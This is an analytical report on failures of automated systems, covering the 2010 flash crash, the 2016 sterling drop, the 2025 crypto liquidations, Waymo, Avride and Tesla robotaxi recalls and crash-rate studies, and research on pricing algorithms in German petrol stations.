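Sarao was accused of spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before anyone can accept. Other traders and their software treat a large number of offers to sell as a sign that the price will fall. Sarao used a program that kept his offers a few steps above the current price and moved them whenever the price moved, so that they stayed visible but rarely traded. According to the CFTC, his offers made up at least a fifth of all visible offers to sell E-minis on May 6.

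In 2016 Sarao pleaded guilty in a US court to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement. His plea did not establish that he had caused the crash.

The timing makes it harder to argue that Sarao's orders caused the crash. He had run the program for more than two hours while the market fell gradually, and he switched it off at about 2:40, just before the steepest part of the plunge. His orders could have made the market more fragile by discouraging buyers earlier on, but they could not have directly pushed down the price at 2:45 because they were no longer in the market. Researchers who later examined every order in the market, millisecond by millisecond, thought it highly unlikely that his orders had caused the crash.

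The account records list only completed trades, not orders that a spoofer cancels in time, so Kirilenko and colleagues could not have used them to detect his scheme or rule it out. A record of all orders does show the scheme, but no record can show what other traders would have done if they had not seen his offers.

CME Group (2015) responded to the arrest by repeating that the futures market had not caused the crash, and added that the regulators had agreed. This overstates the regulators' support, since their report describes liquidity collapsing first in the E-mini. The company said it would look at any new information.

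### The fall in sterling, October 2016

Several years after the 2010 crash, other markets had similarly abrupt price swings. On October 15, 2014, prices of US government bonds, one of the most heavily traded investments in the world, jumped and fell back within minutes. Shortly after midnight in London on October 7, 2016, the British pound fell by about 9% against the dollar, then recovered much of the loss within minutes.

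A January 2017 investigation by the Bank for International Settlements found no single cause. The time of day contributed because few traders were at work, and some of them had less experience with sterling or less authority to take risks. Some of the selling came from a feedback loop in options. A bank that has promised to pay customers if the pound falls can protect itself by selling pounds, but it has to sell more as the pound drops.

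An automatic pause also seems to have made matters worse. When sterling futures fell too fast in 2016, CME Group's exchange in Chicago halted trading in them, much as it had done with the E-mini in 2010. The 2010 pause covered the market where the selling was concentrated, but most currency trading takes place between banks and on other platforms, where it continued during the 2016 pause. Some firms' software relied on the futures price as a guide, and without it those firms stopped offering to buy.

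The investigators had less data than those who studied the E-mini because currency trading has no central record of who traded with whom. They combined data from separate platforms with accounts from market participants. They could describe the conditions in which the pound fell, but not who made the first large sales or why. They concluded that flash events were appearing in a wider range of fast electronic markets, including some whose size had once seemed to protect them.

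### Cryptocurrency liquidations, October 2025

Cryptocurrency exchanges let customers borrow heavily to bet on prices. A customer with $1,000 might control $10,000 worth of bitcoin, so a 10% fall would wipe out the whole stake. The exchange's software sells the bitcoin before the price falls that far, without asking the customer, so that the exchange isn't left with the loss. These forced sales, called liquidations, push the price down further, which brings other borrowers to their limits and leads to more liquidations.

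On October 10, 2025, President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and cryptocurrency prices dropped sharply. Within a day, exchanges had liquidated more than $19 billion of positions belonging to over 1.6 million traders, according to CoinGlass, which compiles exchange data. Bitcoin fell by more than 10%, and many smaller currencies, which had far fewer standing offers to buy, fell much further.

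The total measures the size of the positions, not what their owners lost. If all the owners had borrowed as heavily as the customer with $1,000, their own stakes would have come to about $1.9 billion. But the count was probably incomplete, because some exchanges, including Binance, the largest, published only a sample of their liquidations during busy periods.

The loop was more direct than the one in 2010, when the mutual fund company's program ignored the price and sold faster because volume had risen. Liquidation software sells because the price has fallen, so each sale can help trigger the next. It also can't wait as long, because an exchange that delays may have to cover the borrower's loss.

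When forced sales could not cover the losses, some exchanges also closed customers' profitable positions. This protected the exchanges but could hurt cautious traders. Someone who owned one currency and had bet against another to balance the risk might lose the second position and be left exposed as the price of the first fell.

A pricing fault added to the damage at Binance. Customers could secure their loans with USDe, a digital token meant to be worth one dollar. The token fell to about 65 cents on Binance but stayed much closer to a dollar on other large markets. Because Binance valued the token at the price on its own exchange, its software treated some customers as having lost about a third of their security and liquidated their positions. The company later paid about $283 million in compensation. It maintains that the token fell only after the wider market had reached its low, which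 would mean that the fault increased its customers' losses but did not start the crash.

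## Faults repeated across robotaxi fleets

A robotaxi company's cars run much the same software, so they can make the same mistake on different streets on the same day. Binance had a similar problem when it undervalued one token and so misjudged every customer who had used that token to secure a loan. Most of the public evidence about such faults in robotaxis comes from recall filings. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA, with the number of vehicles affected, a chronology and a remedy. Because the company writes this report itself, the report is good evidence of what the company knew and when it acted, but weaker evidence that the remedy worked.

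| Filed | Company | Fault | Vehicles | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec. 10, 2025 | Waymo | Drives on past a stopped school bus | 3,067 | No collisions |
| July 2, 2026 | Waymo | Enters freeway construction zones | 3,871 | None listed |
| Aug. 20, 2026 | Avride | Changes lanes without yielding | 223 | 16 crashes in a related investigation, one with a minor injury |
| Nov. 19, 2026 | Waymo | Enters closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No collisions or injuries |
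| Nov. 19, 2026 | Waymo | Mishandles directions from police at intersections | 4,488 | One collision |

The vehicle counts show how many cars had the software, not how many showed the fault. Press reports sometimes attach a count to the wrong filing. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, cites a report that gave 3,871 vehicles for the November recalls, but that number comes from the July filing. The November filing on closed lanes, 26E-086, covers 4,488 vehicles.

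### School buses

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports, based on video, that an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car had passed, the assistant replied "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it did the same. There was no crash.

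Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were ordinary passenger cars, so human drivers on that street also performed poorly. The Waymo car had at first responded correctly, but it then committed a traffic violation by acting on the assistant's error. Waymo says its cars can reject a suggestion, but this one did not. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and its preliminary account does not explain what the assistant could see.

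A month earlier, Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles because they sometimes drove past stopped school buses. The company explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included a feature that kept cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that change, the software could treat a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and move the car out of the way. As at Knight Capital, a change to one part of the code made an older part harmful.

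The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The first known incident followed on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such incidents, and NHTSA opened its own investigation on October 17. Waymo installed a fix on all the cars between November 5 and 17, finishing eight weeks after the first known incident. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault.

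The January incident happened after that fix, but it doesn't prove that the fix failed. The recalled software made cars drive on because it determined that they were in the way. In Austin, the software seems to have been unable to detect whether the bus's signals were active, and the car moved after a person gave the wrong answer. Correcting one cause of a dangerous behavior leaves the others in place, so children at a bus stop can still face the same danger.

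On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the reported incidents came after November 17, 2025, when Waymo said the fix was on every car.

The fix may still have made the problem rarer. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and roughly 37 weeks of school followed before the inquiry opened. If incidents had continued at the same weekly rate, about four fifths of them would have come after the fix. An even split between before and after would mean the rate had fallen by about three quarters. If 10% had come before and 90% after, the rate would have doubled. The word "most" is compatible with either. A fair comparison would also need to allow for changes in the number of Waymo cars near schools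 and in how many incidents people reported.

Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the reports come mainly from Austin because its school buses carry enforcement cameras, whereas reports from Atlanta depend on somebody noticing. Waymo has argued that its cars were better than human drivers around school buses even before the fixes. Koopman roughly estimates that they were perhaps ten times worse, but he does not show the calculation. Checking either claim would require knowing how often each kind of driver meets a stopped bus.

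Koopman also criticizes what Waymo did while the problem continued. The Austin school district asked the company to stop operating during school bus hours, and Waymo refused. He suggests Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking software to route the cars away from the buses. Either would have protected children even if the engineers had misunderstood the fault.

### Closed freeway lanes

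Waymo tried several times to keep its cars out of freeway construction zones, but NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases of cars entering them in the spring of 2026. In Phoenix, one car on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them. Then, on May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

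Some of these cars may have been carrying passengers. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) mentions a couple in San Francisco whose robotaxi sped through a construction zone that month while police chased it.

Waymo attributed the May entries into construction zones to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the zones, or both. It restricted freeway driving again and updated every car between June 16 and 29. The new software was supposed to recognize construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car if it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote assistants to help a car that had entered a construction zone.

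Waymo says it began returning to freeways on June 25. Passengers may have had to wait longer, since *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) dates the return to late July. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* reported that rides resumed first in Phoenix.

Waymo cars also resumed entering closed lanes after a software update. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recorded eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6. On November 6, Waymo updated the software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing quoted by Wilkins. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes marked as closed by cones.

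California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on November 11, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". It cited three that had driven into a construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, and another that had tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles holding back traffic.

It is unclear whether the three Burlingame cars are the three that Waymo reported for November 9. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates the Burlingame entries to November 5, which would be before the update. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on November 17, dates them to the previous week, which fits November 9 better. This uncertainty matters little for judging the update, because Waymo itself reported three entries after it.

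Waymo also withdrew from freeways elsewhere. It had been using them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). On November 19, Waymo filed the second recall for closed lanes. It had no permanent remedy yet, so it kept its cars off freeways in the meantime.

The company stressed that nobody had been hurt and that its cars were still providing more than half a million trips a week on other streets. A spokesperson quoted by Wilkins called the recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach". That fairly describes filing a recall, but it does not explain why the June software had not solved the problem.

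The counts alone are not enough to tell whether the June software helped. Waymo recorded 13 entries in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, and 11 in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. If its cars drove many more freeway miles in the autumn, entries per mile may have dropped considerably. But any car arriving at speed endangers a construction crew, and the department had allowed Waymo back on the understanding that it had dealt with the problem.

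The other recall of November 19 concerned police officers and other people directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo car followed an officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and the car was in a collision. If the car moved because it could no longer see the officer, the error resembles the one in Tempe, where Uber's software discarded what it had observed. Waymo finished updating the cars on November 6, two weeks before it filed the recall.

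### Why the mistakes come in clusters

Five of the Phoenix entries happened on one day, and all seven Bay Area entries happened on one day. Shared faults tend to produce clusters like these. Suppose seven cars approach a confusing lane closure, and each has a 10% chance of misreading it and driving in. If their errors are independent, as they roughly are for human drivers who can't see one another, the chance that all seven drive in is 0.1 to the seventh power, or one in 10 million. If the cars run identical software and receive identical sensor readings, either all of them misread the closure or none do, so the chance that all seven drive in is one in ten.

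Sharing software bunches errors together without changing their average number, which is 0.7 in both cases. Real robotaxis fall somewhere between the two cases because each car approaches the closure from a slightly different position and in different traffic.

Faults that happen close together are harder to handle when few people are available to respond. A road crew can perhaps deal with one stray car, but seven are harder to stop. Remote assistance has the same limit, because a company can staff it cheaply only if its cars need help at different times.

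### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut off power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Many traffic lights went dark, and Waymo cars stopped at intersections across the city, some blocking traffic. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

Waymo said afterwards that its cars were designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. They handled more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote assistants to confirm that it was safe to go, a precaution the company had introduced when its fleet was smaller. With so many lights out at once, the requests arrived faster than the assistants could answer them, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

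Such a backlog can build quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten assistants can each answer two requests a minute, or 20 in total. On a normal day the cars send five requests a minute, so nobody waits. If a power cut raises this to 50, the backlog grows by 30 requests a minute. After ten minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait 15 minutes for an answer. The backlog eventually stops growing because waiting cars do not send new requests, but by then much of the fleet has stopped.

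The trouble came from many Waymo cars requesting confirmation at the same time, as when many firms' trading software paused together in the 2010 flash crash. The cars' sensors were working, and a request for confirmation is sensible for any one car. The stationary cars may also have made the backlog worse by blocking other Waymo cars, which then needed help themselves, though Waymo has not published figures that would show this.

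Waymo announced a software update that would tell the cars about power cuts so they could cross dark intersections more decisively. This reduces the number of requests but also removes some human checks. Those checks can fail, as in the Austin incident, where the answer came in time but was wrong.

### Avride

Waymo's filings dominate the record partly because it has by far the largest US fleet. Avride, a smaller company that works with Uber, had different faults. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003* summarizes a federal investigation that began on May 6, 2026, after NHTSA identified 16 crashes, many in Dallas and some in Austin. Avride's cars had changed lanes into other vehicles or into their path, failed to slow down for slow or stopped vehicles, and hit stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. One crash, in Dallas in December 2025, caused a minor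 injury that did not require hospital treatment.

All the cars had a safety monitor in the driver's seat to prevent such crashes. NHTSA said the cars' performance might indicate both "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence". Avride replied that its rate of incidents per mile had fallen steadily.

In August, Avride recalled 223 vehicles because their software might change lanes, merge or veer without yielding or keeping a safe distance. The company was to update all of them by the end of the month. The description of the defect does not mention failures to brake or collisions with stationary objects. Those crashes may have had the same cause, or Avride may have been dealing with them separately.

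Without mileage figures, we can tell little from Avride's 16 crashes about how it compares with Waymo, even though its recall covered only 223 vehicles. The faults also came to light differently. Avride's caused collisions, which companies have to report. Most of Waymo's recalled faults were traffic violations without a collision, which are easier to miss unless a bus camera, a police officer or the company's own monitoring catches them.

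### One update for every car

Although a shared fault can affect a whole fleet, a company can correct it in every car faster than anyone could correct a bad habit in every human driver. Waymo took 12 days to install the school-bus fix on all its cars and 13 days to install the June freeway software. It owns the whole fleet, so it doesn't have to notify thousands of owners.

The number of incidents that a shared fault will probably cause is roughly:

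incidents = n × r × t

Here n is the number of cars with the fault, r is the number of incidents per car per week, and t is the number of weeks until the fault is gone. A fast update makes t small only if the engineers have understood the problem. If they haven't, t keeps growing, and n grows too if the company is adding cars.

Releasing new software to a few cars first limits how many cars share a fault while engineers look for it. This works best for faults that show up often, because a fault that appears only in unusual situations can easily stay hidden while few cars have it. Waymo's August 2025 release took about four weeks to reach most of the fleet, and the first known incident with a school bus came after that.

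Keeping the cars away from the situation makes r zero, even if nobody knows the cause. It is the only measure in these cases that was certain to work, and Waymo used it on freeways after its updates had failed. Waymo also restricted its cars in an earlier recall, according to Rivers. That recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), was for cars that might slow down for a flooded lane on faster roads but not stop. Every affected car had received an interim remedy.

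The restrictions have drawbacks, such as longer trips for passengers. A commenter on Koopman's post objected more broadly that if driverless cars prevent many deaths overall, it may be worth accepting that they do worse in a few rare situations. This is a good argument against taking the whole fleet off the road, but a much weaker one against keeping the cars off freeways, or away from school buses for a few hours a day, because Waymo can do that and still offer most of its rides.

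The recall system gives outsiders little way to judge a fix in advance. In the school-bus filing, Waymo said the new software had passed validation but did not describe the tests. In the July filing, it did not say which of its two explanations applied to which cars. California, however, will not let Waymo return to the state's freeways until it provides evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

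Software updates also make it harder to use past mileage as proof of safety. Koopman argued that if the school-bus failures were new, Waymo's earlier miles had been driven on different software and had not predicted how the cars would behave around buses. Waymo's filing confirms that the behavior was new. Most of the software presumably carries over between releases, so a long driving record is still evidence about common kinds of crash. It is much weaker evidence about rare situations, where one update can change the behavior of every car before anyone notices.

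## Crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers

To find out whether driverless cars crash more or less often than human drivers, researchers have to compare crashes per million miles for both in similar conditions. Recall filings describe particular faults but don't provide this comparison. The crash count, the mileage figure and the choice of human drivers for comparison can each distort the result.

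Whether Waymo's driverless cars crash more often than human drivers depends on which crashes are counted. From July 2021 to December 2024, the cars covered about 50 million miles and had 372 public-road crashes that Waymo had to report to NHTSA. That is about 7.4 per million miles, more than 80% above the police-reported rate of about 4.1 for human drivers in the same areas. The two rates are not directly comparable, because companies then had to report any physical contact, while people report fewer than half of their crashes to the police. After researchers removed the contacts that an ordinary driver would probably not have reported, 64 crashes remained, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% below the human rate.

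Mileage figures can also be misleading, because the official ones for human drivers are estimates. In the Phoenix area, the estimated distance driven on roads other than freeways fell from 24.3 billion miles in 2023 to 19.8 billion in 2024. The number of crashes barely changed, so the human crash rate rose from 4.56 to 5.55 per million miles.

The meaning of a crash-rate comparison also depends on which human drivers it includes. An average that includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers describes how people actually drive, but it is a lower standard than the attentive driver Waymo modeled for the Santa Monica crash.

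### The IIHS study

These figures come from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). IIHS, which US car insurers fund, paid for the study. The researchers read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name.

Three researchers judged whether each crash was serious enough to count. At least two had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They always counted a crash in which an airbag had deployed. If someone had complained of pain but left the scene, they usually judged the crash too minor. They didn't rely on repair costs or towing, because a slight knock can break an expensive sensor and disable a driverless car.

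They also counted the doubtful cases, which made up 39 of Waymo's 64 crashes. With only the 25 clear ones, Waymo's rate would have been 0.5 per million miles, or 88% below the human rate. Even with all 64 counted, Waymo's rate would match the human rate only if they had wrongly excluded 139 of the 308 Waymo crashes they left out.

As a check, the researchers looked for signs of police involvement and found them in 16% of the crashes they had judged too minor, 42% of the doubtful ones and 68% of the clear ones. They thought this meant their count might be too high, but the percentages work out to about 180 crashes with police involvement, more than the 159 they counted across all companies. Raising Waymo's count in the same proportion would still leave its rate about 64% below the human rate.

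The results varied by city:

| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

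The Austin figure is almost meaningless, since one fewer crash would have made Waymo's rate there about half the human rate. The San Francisco figure is also uncertain. With 25 crashes, a rough 95% range puts Waymo's rate 4% to 58% below the human rate. The human data there also cover Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo drove mostly in San Francisco itself.

Waymo did a larger share of its driving in Phoenix than the human drivers in the sample did, but this hardly affected the overall comparison. If people had divided their miles among the four areas as Waymo did, their crash rates would imply about 192 crashes in 50 million miles, and Waymo's 64 would be 67% lower.

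### Which crashes are rarer

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Waymo rate ÷ human rate (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-ended another vehicle | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.37) |
| Rear-ended by another vehicle | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35 to 1.03) |
| Struck at an angle or side-on | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.39 (0.26 to 0.59) |
| Sideswipe | 9 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.23 (0.12 to 0.45) |
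| Only one vehicle | 4 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.15 (0.06 to 0.40) |
| Involved a pedestrian | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.24 (0.03 to 1.69) |
| Involved a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69) |
| Caused a nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32) |

The rates are per million miles, and some crashes appear in more than one row. A range that includes 1 is compatible with no difference. The data therefore can't show whether Waymo's cars are safer for pedestrians and cyclists, who have the least protection.

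The injury figure makes Waymo's driving look somewhat safer than it is, because 31 of its 64 cars in these crashes were empty and so there were fewer people to hurt. Fewer injuries are still a benefit, unless robotaxis add so many miles of traffic that the total number of crashes rises.

### Waymo's own study and the insurance claims

Waymo's researchers published their own comparison in 2025, covering 56.7 million miles. They handled unreported human crashes differently, adding an estimate of them to the human total and separately examining severe outcomes, such as airbag deployments, which people are more likely to report. Jang (2026) summarizes the results by crash type in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and single-vehicle crashes with injuries were also significantly rarer.

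The two studies agree on the direction of the difference, but they share most of their evidence. IIHS took its Waymo mileage from the company's study, so the miles overlap heavily, and both studies relied on crash reports that Waymo filed. Their agreement shows that the result doesn't depend on one way of handling unreported crashes, but it can't reveal an error in Waymo's mileage or crash descriptions.

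Insurance claims are another way to count crashes, and the people who file them have a strong reason to come forward. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) cites an analysis that found nine property damage claims and two injury claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, a mileage figure supplied by Waymo. The claim rates were 88% and 92% lower, respectively, than those for human drivers in the same areas, and 86% and 90% lower than those for human drivers of newer cars with modern driver assistance. These reductions may be larger than in the IIHS study because liability claims mostly concern crashes for which Waymo might be to blame.

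### A comparison that needs no mileage

Most other companies don't publish their driverless miles, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang instead measures what share of crashes belongs to each type. A large language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, classified the companies' crash descriptions, and Jang compared the results with a national sample of police-reported crashes. The comparison covers 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024, of which 456 or 576 were driverless, depending on the definition.

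Two differences held up however Jang defined a reportable crash. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, typically a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, had 0.23 to 0.46 times the share they have among human crashes. For single-vehicle crashes the figure was 0.19 to 0.56. (These ranges use the broader definition of driverless.)

A smaller share doesn't by itself mean fewer crashes per mile, since some other type may simply have become more common. The two kinds of evidence fit together like this:

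ratio of rates for one type = ratio of overall rates × ratio of shares

In the IIHS data, single-vehicle crashes made up 6.3% of Waymo's crashes and 13.3% of human drivers' crashes, a ratio of 0.47. Multiplying this by the overall ratio of 0.32 gives 0.15, the figure in the table above. The 0.47 ratio also falls within Jang's range.

The finding about turns is less certain because NHTSA's records have no separate field that Jang could use to check how the model classified those crashes. But the model would have to have missed more than half of them to account for the difference.

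Automated cars and human drivers differ most clearly in rear-end crashes. Every two-vehicle rear-end crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle, so human drivers as a group hit other vehicles as often as they are hit. Among the more serious of these crashes, Jang found that automated cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit, with a 95% range of 5 to 23.

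Abrupt braking is unlikely to be the main reason for such a low ratio at Waymo. It could lower the ratio by causing more people to run into automated cars, but in the IIHS rates, other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars no more often per mile than they did human-driven cars, and perhaps less often.

### Problems in the federal records

Companies fill in NHTSA's forms differently. For a driverless car, Waymo enters "None" as the driver, but Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who selects only the crashes marked "None" gets 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company, and may mistake Waymo's record for the whole industry's.

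Towing is a poor measure of severity because companies often tow an automated car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. Across all years, Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. Collisions while reversing appear about ten times as common among automated cars if any tow counts as a sign of a serious crash, but none remain in the sample if only the other vehicle's tow counts.

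Empty cars distort injury figures for the whole industry, as they do for Waymo. Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the apparent difference in how often crashes cause injuries.

The descriptions also have gaps. In about 18% of the crashes in which an airbag deployed, the company recorded the deployment in a separate field but left it out of the description. The companies' wording may also influence whoever reads it. Of 26 crashes in which the point of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, the language model identified only seven from the text. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points for the rear-end comparison.

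Teoh and colleagues found redactions in nearly all the descriptions they read, and companies had blacked out some entirely. The researchers also had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents before they could begin. In June 2025, NHTSA raised its threshold for reporting minor damage, which should make future comparisons easier but complicates comparisons with earlier years. The researchers want companies to report their mileage every month, by location and by whether a person was supervising.

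### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and a human safety monitor in each. It had reported 14 crashes after about eight months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026).

The newest tally, from the newsletter Motorhead (2026) in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, lists 43 crashes since July 2025, 19 with a monitor on board and 24 without. Tesla's driverless cars had covered nearly 2 million miles by the end of September 2026, so the 24 crashes without a monitor work out to about 12 reported crashes per million miles.

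That is three times the human rate in the IIHS study, but the count is not limited to crashes that an ordinary driver would report. If only 22% of the crashes were that serious, as in the IIHS sample, the rate would be about 2.6, below the human figure. The real share is probably higher, because NHTSA no longer requires reports of the most trivial contacts. The newsletter's title therefore implies more certainty than the robotaxi figures support.

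Some of the reported crashes are minor. Tesla's Cybercab, a model without a steering wheel or pedals, entered commercial service on September 3, 2026, according to NHTSA (2026). Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, counts four driverless crashes and four in supervised versions with manual controls. They include one involving a pothole at 5 mph and a collision at 53 mph with unknown injuries. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces another pothole report, which counts as an injury crash because a passenger reportedly sought medical care.

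Tesla's own statements don't give a reliable crash rate for its driverless cars. In July 2026 the company cited more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Federal records show about three driverless crashes a month at that time, so the claim depends on what Tesla considers notable. In December, Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles, but it was unclear whether this included supervised driving (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). Dividing driverless crashes by a total that includes supervised miles would make the driverless cars look far safer than they were.

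Human monitors are another difficulty because they may prevent crashes that the software would have caused, so a supervised car's record measures the person and the software together. Remote drivers can also cause crashes. In five of the 43 crashes, a remote driver was steering the Tesla, yet the company reported that its automated system was engaged. In four of them, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself. Motorhead found no such crash in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company.

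### Too few miles to measure deaths

Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in the IIHS study, but this says little about their risk of killing someone. Human drivers in the sample were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have expected 1.1 in its 50 million miles, and the chance of having none would still have been about one in three:

e^(−1.1) ≈ 0.33

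Waymo would have needed to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its fatal crash rate was lower than that of human drivers. It passed 200 million miles in February 2026, so a new study could begin to answer the question, though even one or two fatal crashes would raise the mileage needed.

The IIHS data cover four areas that Waymo had chosen. They end in 2024 and exclude freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use at the time. A new city may have different roads and weather, and each software release can change the risk. In the insurance paper, Jang estimates how much weight an insurer should give a city's own record instead of the average for all cities. Even with 116 million Waymo miles of data, that weight was only 12% to 46%. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, describes the cars as safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" in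 IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

### A lower average with new kinds of failure

A crash rate combines all types of crashes, so a large reduction in common ones can outweigh an increase in rare ones. Suppose Waymo's cars had caused five more crashes during the IIHS study through some mistake that human drivers never make. Their rate would have risen from 1.28 to 1.38 crashes per million miles, still 66% below the human rate. An engineer looking only at the total might never notice the new mistake.

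Dangerous behavior that causes no collision doesn't affect the crash rate. Waymo's illegal passes of school buses and entries into closed freeway lanes would have barely changed it. Blocking an ambulance would also have had little effect. In October 2026, NHTSA (2026) opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. The agency's file listed four reports and no crashes.

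Crash counts also leave out most of what happens after the first impact. The Cruise taxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco would have counted as one crash even if it had stayed where it first stopped. The dragging could appear only as a more severe injury, with no record that the software had caused it.

A new fault may endanger different people from those who benefit from a lower average crash rate. Fewer collisions at intersections mainly protect people in cars, while the school-bus fault put children on foot at risk.

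## Do pricing algorithms raise prices when nothing is broken?

Pricing software can also cost customers money when it works as its owner wants. Programs that track one another's prices may settle on a supracompetitive price, one higher than independent competition would produce. Competitors who agree on such a price are colluding, which antitrust law forbids. But sellers may also stop cutting prices because each has learned that its rivals will respond by cutting theirs. Economists call this tacit collusion, and most countries' laws do not prohibit it because the sellers never communicate. Since the price never looks absurd, researchers have to compare many ordinary prices to find the effect.

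### German petrol stations

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used these records to study what happened after pricing software that learns from data became widely available to stations in 2017.

The records don't show which stations bought the software, so the economists inferred it. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe the method in an article also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. For each station, they measured how often it changed its price in a day, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how strongly its price responded to crude oil costs and local weather. They then looked for the week when each measure changed most sharply. One sudden change could have many causes, so they counted a station as an adopter only if at least two measures changed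 within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

Stations that buy pricing software may differ from other stations, for instance by having more ambitious managers. To allow for this, the economists used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted it as a sign that the brand's headquarters was encouraging adoption. They estimated that the software raised a station's margin, the gap between its retail and wholesale prices, by about 15%. The estimate could be wrong if a brand changed its pricing policy in some other way at the same time.

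Margins did not rise at stations without a local competitor. In markets with two or three stations, they rose by almost 40%, but only if every station had adopted the software. If the software only predicted demand better, it should have helped lone stations too, so the pattern suggests that it weakened competition.

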